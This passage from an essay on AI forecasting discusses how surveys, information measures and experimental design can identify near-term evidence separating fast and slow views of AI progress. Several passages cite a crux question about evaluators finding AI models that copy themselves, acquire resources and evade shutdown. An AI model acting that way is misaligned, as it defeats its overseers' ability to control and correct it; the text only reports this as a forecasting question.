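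By late November 2026 there was a near-term event to disagree about, because Kokotajlo's probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 had passed 50%. He could hardly have signed the essay's sentence about strong AGI again. A repeat of the 2025 search would immediately find a disagreement, but one close to the long-run dispute itself. The essay's signatories had promised to develop metrics that would show earlier which future was coming.

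### Newman, Lifland and the word "much"

Steve Newman, one of the lead drafters of CSET's workshop report, discussed the failed search for near-term disagreements in a 2026 article. The article compared the view that AI's effects will be explosive with the view that they will be slower and more complicated. He wrote that people underappreciate that the two views' predictions do not diverge until strong AGI arrives. He then spent much of the article weighing current evidence for one view or the other.

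Lifland pointed out the contradiction in a comment. Taken literally, Newman's sentence meant that there would be no evidence to distinguish the views before strong AGI, and so nothing to weigh. Lifland expected a good deal of evidence before then, but thought people would have to interpret it carefully and run experiments to get more. He worried that in practice they would not change their minds, because no single result would be decisive. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point. He added "much" to his claim that the views "do not diverge", and acknowledged that even this might be inadequate.

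Newman moved from the strong form of the thesis to the weak one by using that word. Researchers have since used structured surveys of forecasters to try to measure how much evidence particular questions provide.

In the same exchange, Lifland and Newman disagreed about what AI companies' revenue showed. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $60 billion. Lifland thought this outweighed anecdotes about companies struggling to use AI. Newman found the figure extraordinarily high for such a young technology but low for AI as capable as the benchmark scores implied, and he took the shortfall as a sign of real obstacles to adoption. *AI 2027* had predicted revenue in advance but the bottleneck side had not, so Lifland and Newman had only one of the two predictions they needed for a likelihood ratio.

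## Surveys that measured how informative short-term questions are

Christiano, Yudkowsky and the others had to think of good questions as they talked. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more useful, collected dozens of candidate questions and asked people in advance how each answer would change their long-run views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one such project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

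The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. Eleven, mostly safety researchers, were concerned about AI. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions.

The two groups disagreed about how fast AI would change the world as well as how dangerous it would be. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The sceptics' median was 2%, and every sceptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's.

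Participants argued on a forum and held one-to-one calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. By the end, both groups could state the other's arguments well, but their forecasts hardly converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

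### Value of information and value of discrimination

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for crux questions. The organisers turned the best into precise forecasting questions, of which 33 got about ten minutes of each participant's time and four got about an hour. For each question C, participants gave the probability of a yes and their probability of catastrophe, U, if the answer was yes. The organisers then worked out the forecast for a no, since a consistent person's two conditional forecasts must average out to the present one:

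P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

Value of information measures how much the answer would change one person's forecast, on average. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, this time between the forecast after the answer and the forecast before it:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U))

For a yes-or-no event, KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The institute used base-10 logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits.

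In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. She would raise her catastrophe forecast to 28% if that happens, so she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. These updated forecasts diverge from her original one by 0.0265 and 0.0089 bits, so the question is worth 0.35 × 0.0265 + 0.65 × 0.0089, or 0.015 bits. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.72 bits to her. The question therefore provides about 2% of the maximum, roughly what the concerned group's best questions achieved.

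Value of discrimination measures how much the answer would change the disagreement between two people. If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is the divergence summed in both directions, which simplifies to the gap between the forecasts times the gap between their log odds:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a) = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

VOD = D now − [p × D if C + (1 − p) × D if not C]

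Here p is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, which the institute calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should expect to disagree less once they know the answer.

The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, the figures were:

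| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | D in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.64 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 2.31 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 1.33 |

Blake put the probability of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which makes p about 22%. The expected disagreement is then 1.55 bits, so the best question in the study would close 5.35% of it. Rosenberg and colleagues present this as a reduction of 1.2 points in the 22.7-point gap. But the 5.35% applies to D, which is measured in bits, and weighting the percentage-point gaps by p gives a reduction of only about 1.0 point.

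Even that point depends on the compromise. Yael cannot consistently expect her own forecast to fall, so if her 31.5% chance of a yes is right, the average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points. It is 20.9 points if Blake's 15% is right. The gap is expected to narrow almost entirely because Yael may have overestimated the chance of a yes. If two people agree on that chance, they cannot expect the answer to narrow the plain gap between their long-run forecasts on average, although one of the two answers might.

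### What would move each side

The table gives the groups' median answers for some of the most and least informative questions resolving by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows do not always add up.

| Question | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / no | Disagreement closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI that can replicate and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 5.4% |
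| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 2.1% |
| Computing power needed for a top benchmark score falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters' median risk of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −10.3% |
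| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.1% |
| US government requires testing before AI is deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% |

If the evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would multiply their forecast by ten, but the sceptics considered this very unlikely. Most of the expected convergence comes from the more likely outcome, in which several more years pass without the dangerous abilities and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried.

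Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The question about safety researchers would be expected to widen the disagreement, because the likely answer is no, which would worry the concerned group more and leave the median sceptic's view unchanged. Apart from these questions about their own peers, the groups' five most informative questions had nothing in common. The concerned group focused on progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics focused on lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI behaviour.

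Individual participants found some questions more informative than these group medians suggest. The median of their highest scores was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Someone with a forecast of 25% would get a score of about 5% from a question with a 20% chance of a yes, if a yes would cut their forecast to 6% and a no would raise it to 30%. The 5.3% and 9.5% figures are probably too high, because the highest of more than thirty rough answers is likely to be high partly by chance.

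### Disagreements that would teach nobody anything

The last row of the table doesn't fit the pattern of the failed searches. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing, and the sceptics gave 10%. A yes would give a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of the concerned group, and a no would give 4.5 in favour of the sceptics. On average, the answer would provide about 2 bits of evidence if the concerned group's probability was right and 1.7 bits if the sceptics' was, compared with about 0.05 bits for the olympiad bet.

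Yet learning the answer would not have changed the median participant's forecast of catastrophe on either side. The answer would show which group understood American regulation better, and neither group seems to have thought its view of regulation followed from its view of AI risk.

More than half of each group considered 4% economic growth in the United States irrelevant to AI risk, partly because the country has grown that fast before. Worldwide growth of 15% would be unmistakable, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. Ten would have raised their estimate of the risk, eight would have lowered it and four would have left it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

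The question about evaluators comes closest to testing the groups' views of AI risk. A yes would favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1, or 4.6 bits, and a no would favour the sceptics' by about 1.3 to 1. The sceptics predicted that a yes would raise their own odds of catastrophe only tenfold, or 3.3 bits, which would still leave their forecast at 1%. One sceptic pointed out that the abilities might exist only in a weak form, and that finding them would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards.

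### From experts' interviews to 75 questions

The participants may not have thought of the right questions. The institute's other project tried to find better ones by starting with experts. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that could lead to an outcome, with the probability of the outcome revised after each event.

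The interviewer first asked for the person's probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events, each at least 10% likely by an early date such as 2030, that would raise this probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, described it in more detail and gave a revised probability. The interviewer and interviewee then repeated these steps for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The institute promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

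Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with precise terms. Eight sceptical superforecasters, who had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration, first spent about a minute on each question. The institute then chose a smaller set for a survey with about 20 minutes per question. In the end, it could compare 13 of its own questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

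Among the questions resolving in 2030, the institute's questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). The most informative of the institute's questions was whether AI systems would be preventing a substantial number of people from voting, moving freely, or getting access to money, the internet, housing or work. It scored 3.55% of the maximum value of information. The most informative popular question, whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Questions about AI playing chess and making films scored zero.

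The institute's 2030 questions scored an average of 1.2% of the maximum, and the popular ones a little over 0.1%. Even a score of 1.2% reflects only a small change in a forecast. For someone who puts the risk at 0.25%, the superforecasters' average, a question with a 30% chance of a yes would score about 1.2% if a yes raised that forecast to 0.41% and a no lowered it to 0.18%.

One superforecaster also raised the average by scoring 25% of the maximum on the top question. This person gave a yes only a 0.5% chance but predicted a hundredfold increase in risk if it happened. The other seven scored about 0.5% of the maximum on average. Leaving out that one answer would lower the average for the 2030 questions from 1.2% to about 0.8%.

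The ratio of nine also needs careful interpretation. It doesn't describe all 75 questions, because the institute had picked most of its 13 for their high scores in the first round, in which the same superforecasters did some of the rating. And platform users choose questions that interest them, without considering what the answers would reveal about 2100. Still, it is useful to know that popularity is such a poor guide to how informative a question is, since the public has the most forecasts on popular questions.

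Eleven concerned experts rated random subsets of the questions. For them, questions resolving in 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum, and those resolving between 2050 and 2070 averaged 5.9% (p = .043). This is fairly direct support for the weak form of the thesis, because these experts take the danger seriously and the questions were designed to be informative. The superforecasters' averages hardly differed, at 1.2% and 1.5%.

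Several answers together could change forecasts more than any single answer. Seven of the superforecasters gave forecasts for every combination of answers to four top questions, two resolving by 2030 and two by 2050. Their average risk estimate would rise from 0.94% to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. The adversarial collaboration did not include combinations, so its 5% is the effect of one answer, not a limit on what people could learn by 2030.

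### Near-term accuracy and long-run views

If people with one long-run view consistently made better short-term forecasts, that would be another kind of evidence, even if no single question was a good crux. But the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had suggested that such a comparison would be difficult. Rosenberg and colleagues recall that AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament often agreed about short-term developments, even though their median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% and 0.38%, respectively.

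The experts and superforecasters did disagree about when AI would first win gold at the mathematical olympiad. The experts' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by twice as much. This is some evidence that the experts had a better sense of the pace of AI progress. How strong it is depends on how likely each group thought such an early date was, which the medians don't show, and on whether these forecasts had much to do with the groups' views on extinction.

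In the larger 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI found that people with these short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, for instance on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. But the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

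This is weaker evidence of a tie than it sounds, because the survey included few people who expected slow progress. Nine in ten respondents expected such machines by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "longer" group still had timelines that most economists would call short. The forecasting errors also did not all go in the same direction. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%. Although respondents were unusually bullish about AI, their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, just over half the actual $30.4 billion.

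### Predicted updates and real ones

Both of the institute's measures assume that people will change their minds in the way they predict. The adversarial collaboration gave an early reason to doubt this. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had begun to pay attention. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. That is a change of about 1.8 bits, larger than the predicted change for the median concerned participant in any row of the table except the one about safety researchers changing their minds.

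Predicted updates also depended on how long people thought. One question described two disasters caused by AI within a few years of each other, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes of thought, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe given these disasters was 37%. After an hour it was 17%, presumably because some participants gave more weight to the public reaction. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

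Small samples make the rankings of questions unreliable. When the institute randomly resampled its participants, a few top questions kept their places, such as the one about safety researchers in the concerned group's ranking, but most of the others changed order. In the conditional-trees study, no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant, although the comparison with the popular questions was.

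Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect to learn at most 0.011 bits about whether it will happen, compared with 0.81 bits for someone who puts it at 25%. The first person also cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising their estimate to 1%. Dividing each person's score by its maximum makes the scores comparable, but a sceptic's score then depends on differences between tiny probabilities (one sceptic put the risk at one in a billion), which few people can judge reliably.

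Most of the questions run until 2030, so predicted and real updates cannot be properly compared for some years. At least one question, on whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems, has probably resolved already. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. After the mathematical breakthrough of 2026, the answer is very likely yes, depending on the exact terms. If so, the sceptics' forecast was better by one bit, because they gave the outcome twice the probability. The answer should hardly change either group's view on catastrophe, by their own forecasts. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% given a yes and 0.10% given a no, and the concerned group's was 20% given a yes and about 24% given a no.

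Some sceptics have already raised their estimates of the risk of extinction. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who rated combinations of questions roughly quadrupled theirs, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in those months, or simply thinking through the scenarios, may have caused the increases.

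## Choosing measurements on which the models part early

The surveys relied on people's guesses about how an answer would change their minds. Someone with two explicit models can instead calculate how informative a measurement is likely to be. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and much of their work was for chemists and engineers who had several theories of a process and could run only a few experiments.

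### How statisticians choose an experiment

In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much it should teach on average. His measure uses Shannon entropy, which for two models with probabilities p and 1 − p is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty H is 1 bit at even odds and 0.47 bits at 90 to 10. The expected information from an experiment is the current H minus the average H after the result is known. Suppose the odds are even and an event has a 60% chance under one model and a 30% chance under the other. Learning whether it happens removes 0.07 bits of uncertainty on average. If the chances are 90% and 10%, it removes 0.53 bits. Starting from even odds, the total expected information is at most 1 bit, although a likelihood ratio can provide any number of bits of evidence. The value of information in the institute's surveys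 is this same quantity, calculated for a forecast of catastrophe.

Hunter and Reiner suggested a simpler rule in 1965, which was to measure wherever the models' forecasts differ most. As Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018) recount in *GPdoemd*, Box and Hill objected in 1967 that a wide gap is useless if the forecasts or the measurements are too uncertain. They applied Lindley's idea to the choice between models. If A forecasts a, B forecasts b and both forecasts have variance s², the expected information in nats is at most

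P(A) × P(B) × (a − b)² / s²

The variance s² includes uncertainty about each model's own parameters as well as measurement error, so a vague model lowers the score.

Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti later proposed a criterion that also indicates when to stop trying to tell the models apart. If parameter uncertainty is negligible, their score is 1 + (a − b)²/2σ², and a measurement cannot separate two models unless its score is well above 1. In the earlier comparison of a constant doubling time with a shrinking one, the measurement after three periods would have scored 1.07.

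After a surprise, however, a model's supporters will change its parameters. In 1975 Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a criterion, T-optimality, that gives the rival its best refit before comparing the two:

T = minimum over θ of Σ wᵢ × (F(xᵢ) − B(xᵢ, θ))²

F is the forecast of the model assumed to be true, and B is the rival's forecast with parameters θ. Each xᵢ is a possible measurement, and wᵢ is the share of the effort spent on it. Taking the minimum over θ brings the rival as close to F as possible. The designer then chooses the measurements and shares that make T as large as possible. With n measurements, each with error σ, the expected evidence is nT/(2σ²) nats, the formula used for the earlier "A refitted" columns.

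Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, simulated two ways of using 48 measurements to tell a straight line from a cubic curve. When they spread the measurements equally over four evenly spaced points, a standard test detected the largest curvature they tried 64% of the time. When they used a T-optimal plan, with the two inner points moved outwards and each measured twice as often as each end, the test detected the same curvature 90% of the time.

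The method requires a guess at the true model's parameters, and the plan will be poor if the guess is bad. According to *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013), Atkinson and Fedorov noticed this problem themselves and suggested versions that average over several guesses or prepare for the worst one. It also makes sense to repeat the calculation with the two models' roles swapped.

### Three AI indicators before and after a refit

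Suppose the feedback and bottleneck models forecast three indicators for today and for 6, 12 and 18 months from now. All the numbers in the table are invented. The first two rows count doublings since today, and the third gives the factor by which AI speeds up AI research as a whole. Measurement errors are in doublings, so an error of 0.2 means a typical measurement is off by about 15%.

| Indicator | Feedback forecast | Bottleneck forecast | Error | Nats before refit | Nats after refit |
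|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 0, 1.7, 3.7, 6.2 | 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| Company revenue | 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.8 | 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.1 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 0.04 |
| Research speed-up | 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.2 | 1.1 throughout | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Revenue is the worst indicator after the refit, because an exponential with a slightly higher growth rate almost reproduces the feedback model's forecast. Most of the evidence from the time horizon disappears for the same reason. Before the refit, revenue looks by far the best indicator because accountants measure it so precisely.

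The research speed-up keeps more of its value because the calculation varies only the bottleneck model's level, whereas for time horizon and revenue it varies both the level and the growth rate. The closest version of the bottleneck model is therefore a constant speed-up of 1.5. If its supporters could also let the speed-up grow exponentially, the evidence would fall to 0.03 nats, but they would then be predicting that AI makes AI research faster and faster, which is close to what they deny. They could still say that the growth will stop later, so both sides need to agree beforehand on the highest speed-up that the bottleneck model allows.

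Testers can also use T-optimality to choose the measurement dates. In the earlier six-period example, seven evenly spaced measurements gave 0.5 nats against a refitted exponential. If testers put half of the same effort into a date just after the middle and split the rest between the start and the end, they could expect 0.85 nats, assuming independent errors. They can partly do this later by retesting older AI systems, if companies keep them available.

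### From a dispute to a test

A modeller can turn these ideas into a procedure:

1. Write down the cause in dispute. Here it is whether AI's help with AI research makes progress compound, or whether scarce computing power, human judgement or slow feedback from the real world holds it back.
2. Find the earliest quantity that this cause affects. Both models can accept that AI will do more research tasks and write more code. They part over how much faster research goes as a result. In a comment on Anthropic's chart of how much work its AI does, Narayanan separates delegating tasks from automating them, and both from faster progress. He predicts no discontinuity even if AI does 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs.
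3. Have each model give a probability distribution for that quantity on a stated date, using the same definition.
4. Simulate both models. Draw parameters and errors at random, generate many artificial data sets from each model, let the rival refit, and count how often the wrong model wins.
5. Fix in advance which results would count against each model, and by how much.

The third step can easily go wrong if each side predicts whatever interests it. At the end of the debate Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil said he expected AI to be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam by 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Superintelligence could presumably do both, so if Erdil's predictions come true, they will hardly count against Kokotajlo's.

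For the fourth step, Hainy, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification*, trained a machine-learning classifier to guess which model had produced each simulated data set. A lower error rate on fresh simulations means a better measurement plan. Using the error rate also guards against a flaw in Box and Hill's criterion, which can favour one plan even when another is always more likely to lead to the right conclusion (*Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design*, 2019).

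With the invented numbers above, and the bottleneck model at its closest refit, data on time horizons would favour the wrong model 42% of the time, data on revenue 45%, and data on the research speed-up 23%. To lower the 23% to 5%, testers would have to cut the error in the measured speed-up from 0.5 doublings to 0.23, or about 17%.

For the fifth step, the two sides might agree on what to conclude if AI does 80% of a company's research tasks. A speed-up still below 1.5 could count against the feedback model, and one above 3 and rising could count against the bottleneck model. They would use the simulations to determine how strong that evidence is. They should also test each model's fit separately, because a ranking always produces a winner, even if every model fits badly. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti's procedure can reject all the candidates.

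Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically trigger a policy response. Their warning is compatible with the fifth step, which commits people to an interpretation of the evidence but leaves open how a government should respond.

### The risk of false precision

A model of the 2030s may imply little about next spring, and forcing a near-term forecast from it can produce numbers that nobody believes. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that AI matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, but it published few predictions for the time before then. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which gives this outcome about a 6% chance, tries to supply the missing predictions by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027* to 60% of its length and working backwards. On that timeline,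 AI should have sped up Anthropic's research engineers 1.8-fold by March 2026, almost threefold by June and about fivefold by September.

Those figures make the forecast easier to check, but they depend on assuming smooth progress and on the shape of someone else's scenario. If engineers were only twice as fast in September, Anthropic could fairly reply that it had never predicted they would be five times as fast.

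Honest error bars are the best protection against overstating how well a measurement separates the models. Suppose the feedback model's middle estimate of a speed-up is 3 and the bottleneck model's is 1.3. If both forecasts are uncertain by 0.3 doublings, including measurement error, the expected evidence is 8.1 nats, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of over 3,000. If they are uncertain by a whole doubling, it is 0.7 nats, a ratio of about 2. A modeller who chooses the narrower range just to get a clear test has made up most of the evidence. If the honest range is wide, the measurement will score low, and the modeller should look for another indicator.

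### Comparing the candidate indicators

The table rates nine candidates by when the models part on them, after allowing for refits, and by how well anyone can measure them.

| Indicator | When the models part | Quality of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Hardly at all | Precise until the test becomes too easy |
| Time horizon | Late | Errors of half a doubling or more |
| Coding uplift | Fairly late | Mostly employees' own estimates |
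| Speed-up of AI research as a whole | Early | Poor, and mostly inside companies |
| Progress not explained by computing power | Early | Moderate |
| Company revenue | Late | Precise |
| Adoption outside software | Very late | Surveys use different definitions |
| Interest rates | When investors change their minds | Precise, but with many other causes |
| Productivity growth and capital's share of income | Very late | Slow to appear |

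The indicators people watch most often do a poor job of separating the models. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 22 interviews covered the milestones or evidence that would change the researcher's mind. Coding ability came up eight times and productivity uplift three times. But rapid progress in coding is the easiest kind to reconcile with a bottleneck model, and both camps already expect AI to do very well on benchmarks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues add in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that companies can train AI on any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark.

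#### Newman's list

Steve Newman described a slow and a fast scenario in 2025 and asked what would separate them. In the slow one, AI has had no earth-shaking effects by 2035. In the fast one, AI that can replace people in more than 95% of economic activity could arrive soon after 2028. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists these signs of the fast scenario:

- AI's progress in reasoning continues and spreads to tasks without clear right answers.
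- AI handles work that does not fit into a chat session, and becomes harder to trick.
- People widely use AI agents on the open internet, and give them longer and longer tasks.
- Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts.
- A larger AI model brings a broad advance, and spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
- At least one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models.

Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026 if the fast scenario was right. He was specific about directions but gave few thresholds and no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from the list. Some items test his slow scenario, in which AI has particular difficulty with problems that take people more than a few hours. METR's measurements of up to 27 hours are evidence against that scenario, but much weaker evidence against Narayanan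 and Kapoor, whose argument doesn't need such a limit.

The comments produced a sharper disagreement than the list did. One commenter gave a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would speed up the labour in a leading company's AI research tenfold. Another thought AI short of human level could at most double its speed, because senior researchers' judgement and computing power for experiments would limit it. AI also speeds up researchers only twofold in Newman's slow scenario. If the second commenter gave a tenfold speed-up a 2% chance, reaching it would favour the first commenter by 10 to 1, while missing it would favour the second by only about 1.2 to 1. Reporting the measured speed-up would yield more evidence than recording only whether it reached tenfold.

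#### Uplift instead of time horizon

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project compared indicators for a different purpose, to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives two reasons for preferring coding uplift to time horizon. First, nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, while the required uplift is less uncertain. Second, people disagree strongly about how superexponential the time-horizon trend is, while a bend in the uplift trend matters less.

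The numbers support the first reason. Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20, whereas the full model's median was 32. With (uplift − 1) doubling every five months, these values are three and a half months apart. By contrast, forecasters for *AI 2027* had proposed required time horizons from 1.5 months to 10 years, a range of more than six doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling.

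Time horizons are easier to measure, but their relation to real work is uncertain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's, both gaps of more than five doublings. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, so the two measures differ in growth rate as well as level.

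An indicator can help date a milestone but do little to distinguish the models. Very high coding uplift, for example, is consistent with a bottleneck model if computing power or judgement then limits research. The share of code that AI writes is even less useful. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20 to 40% when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

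#### Progress that computing power does not explain

An analyst can estimate how much AI speeds up research as a whole by subtracting the progress that other causes explain. Suppose better hardware and larger budgets triple the computing power used in AI each year, and better software triples its efficiency. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows ninefold a year. If AI doubles the pace of software progress, efficiency grows ninefold a year and effective compute grows 27-fold. But effective compute would also grow 27-fold without that speed-up if companies increased their computing power ninefold instead of threefold, so the analyst can't tell the two explanations apart from capability scores alone. The analyst has to subtract the growth in computing power, and then the effect of hiring more researchers.

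The remainder includes ordinary luck as well as AI's help. A single lucky discovery can raise it for a few months, whereas a feedback model predicts that it will keep rising.

#### Signs in the wider economy

Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, so it can rise quickly without any speed-up in research. Adoption is hard to measure. Surveys by the consultancy McKinsey, the EU's statistical office and the OECD all report AI use, but *The Agentic Economy* (2026) warns that they cover different firms and that a firm using a tool in one department has not necessarily reorganised around it. Slow adoption also fits both models. Newman noted that inertia and regulation would be weak evidence about how soon very capable AI will arrive unless they slowed AI development itself.

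The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have proposed watching long-term real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon, or who expect a catastrophe, have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. In a common version of the standard growth model, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to the real interest rate. Rates could rise years before growth does. However, they reflect what investors believe, and a feedback model can be right while most investors doubt it. Government borrowing and inflation risk also affect long-term rates.

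William Nordhaus proposed tests for an approaching economic singularity, a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth driven by computing. The tests include whether productivity growth is accelerating and whether capital's share of income is rising. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he concluded that a singularity was not near. These tests suit a slow change that spreads through the whole economy. In *AI 2027*, the intelligence explosion begins inside one company and takes less than a year, so it could be over before it showed up in the national accounts.

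### The metrics promised in "Common Ground"

The metrics that both camps promised in Asterisk do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest project is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which is led from Princeton and includes Kapoor and Narayanan but lists none of the *AI 2027* authors. It gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks and studies in detail how the agents approach them.

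In its first test, an agent built a simple breathing-exercise app and got it into Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which needed human help. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had approved it.

The second test, the study behind the research assignment that AI agents failed in July 2026, comes closer to the dispute. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents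 dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and left more than half of their budget for AI services unspent.

This tests whether research keeps up when coding is no longer the obstacle, and the models' predictions differ on that point. But two papers are a tiny sample. Suppose an agent's chance of success on each paper were 20% under the feedback model and 5% under the bottleneck model. Two failures would favour the bottleneck model by 1.4 to 1. Twenty independent failures would favour it by 31 to 1, and a single success would favour the feedback model by 4 to 1.

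The original authors also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their known views could influence such work, and they want the core team to include people who disagree with them in future. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs. Predictions from the *AI 2027* team on the same tasks would make these tests a direct comparison.

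### Quantities inside companies

Newman thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could see the answer. Outsiders can estimate the progress that computing power does not explain, but only from released AI systems and rough guesses about budgets. If companies keep their best systems for their own research, as two of the interviewed researchers suggested they might, even those estimates will lag behind.

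More disclosure would help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other measures, how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes on capital rather than labour. It asks companies and independent organisations to collect the data and governments to support them. Outside access is already possible on a small scale. For a risk study described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them.

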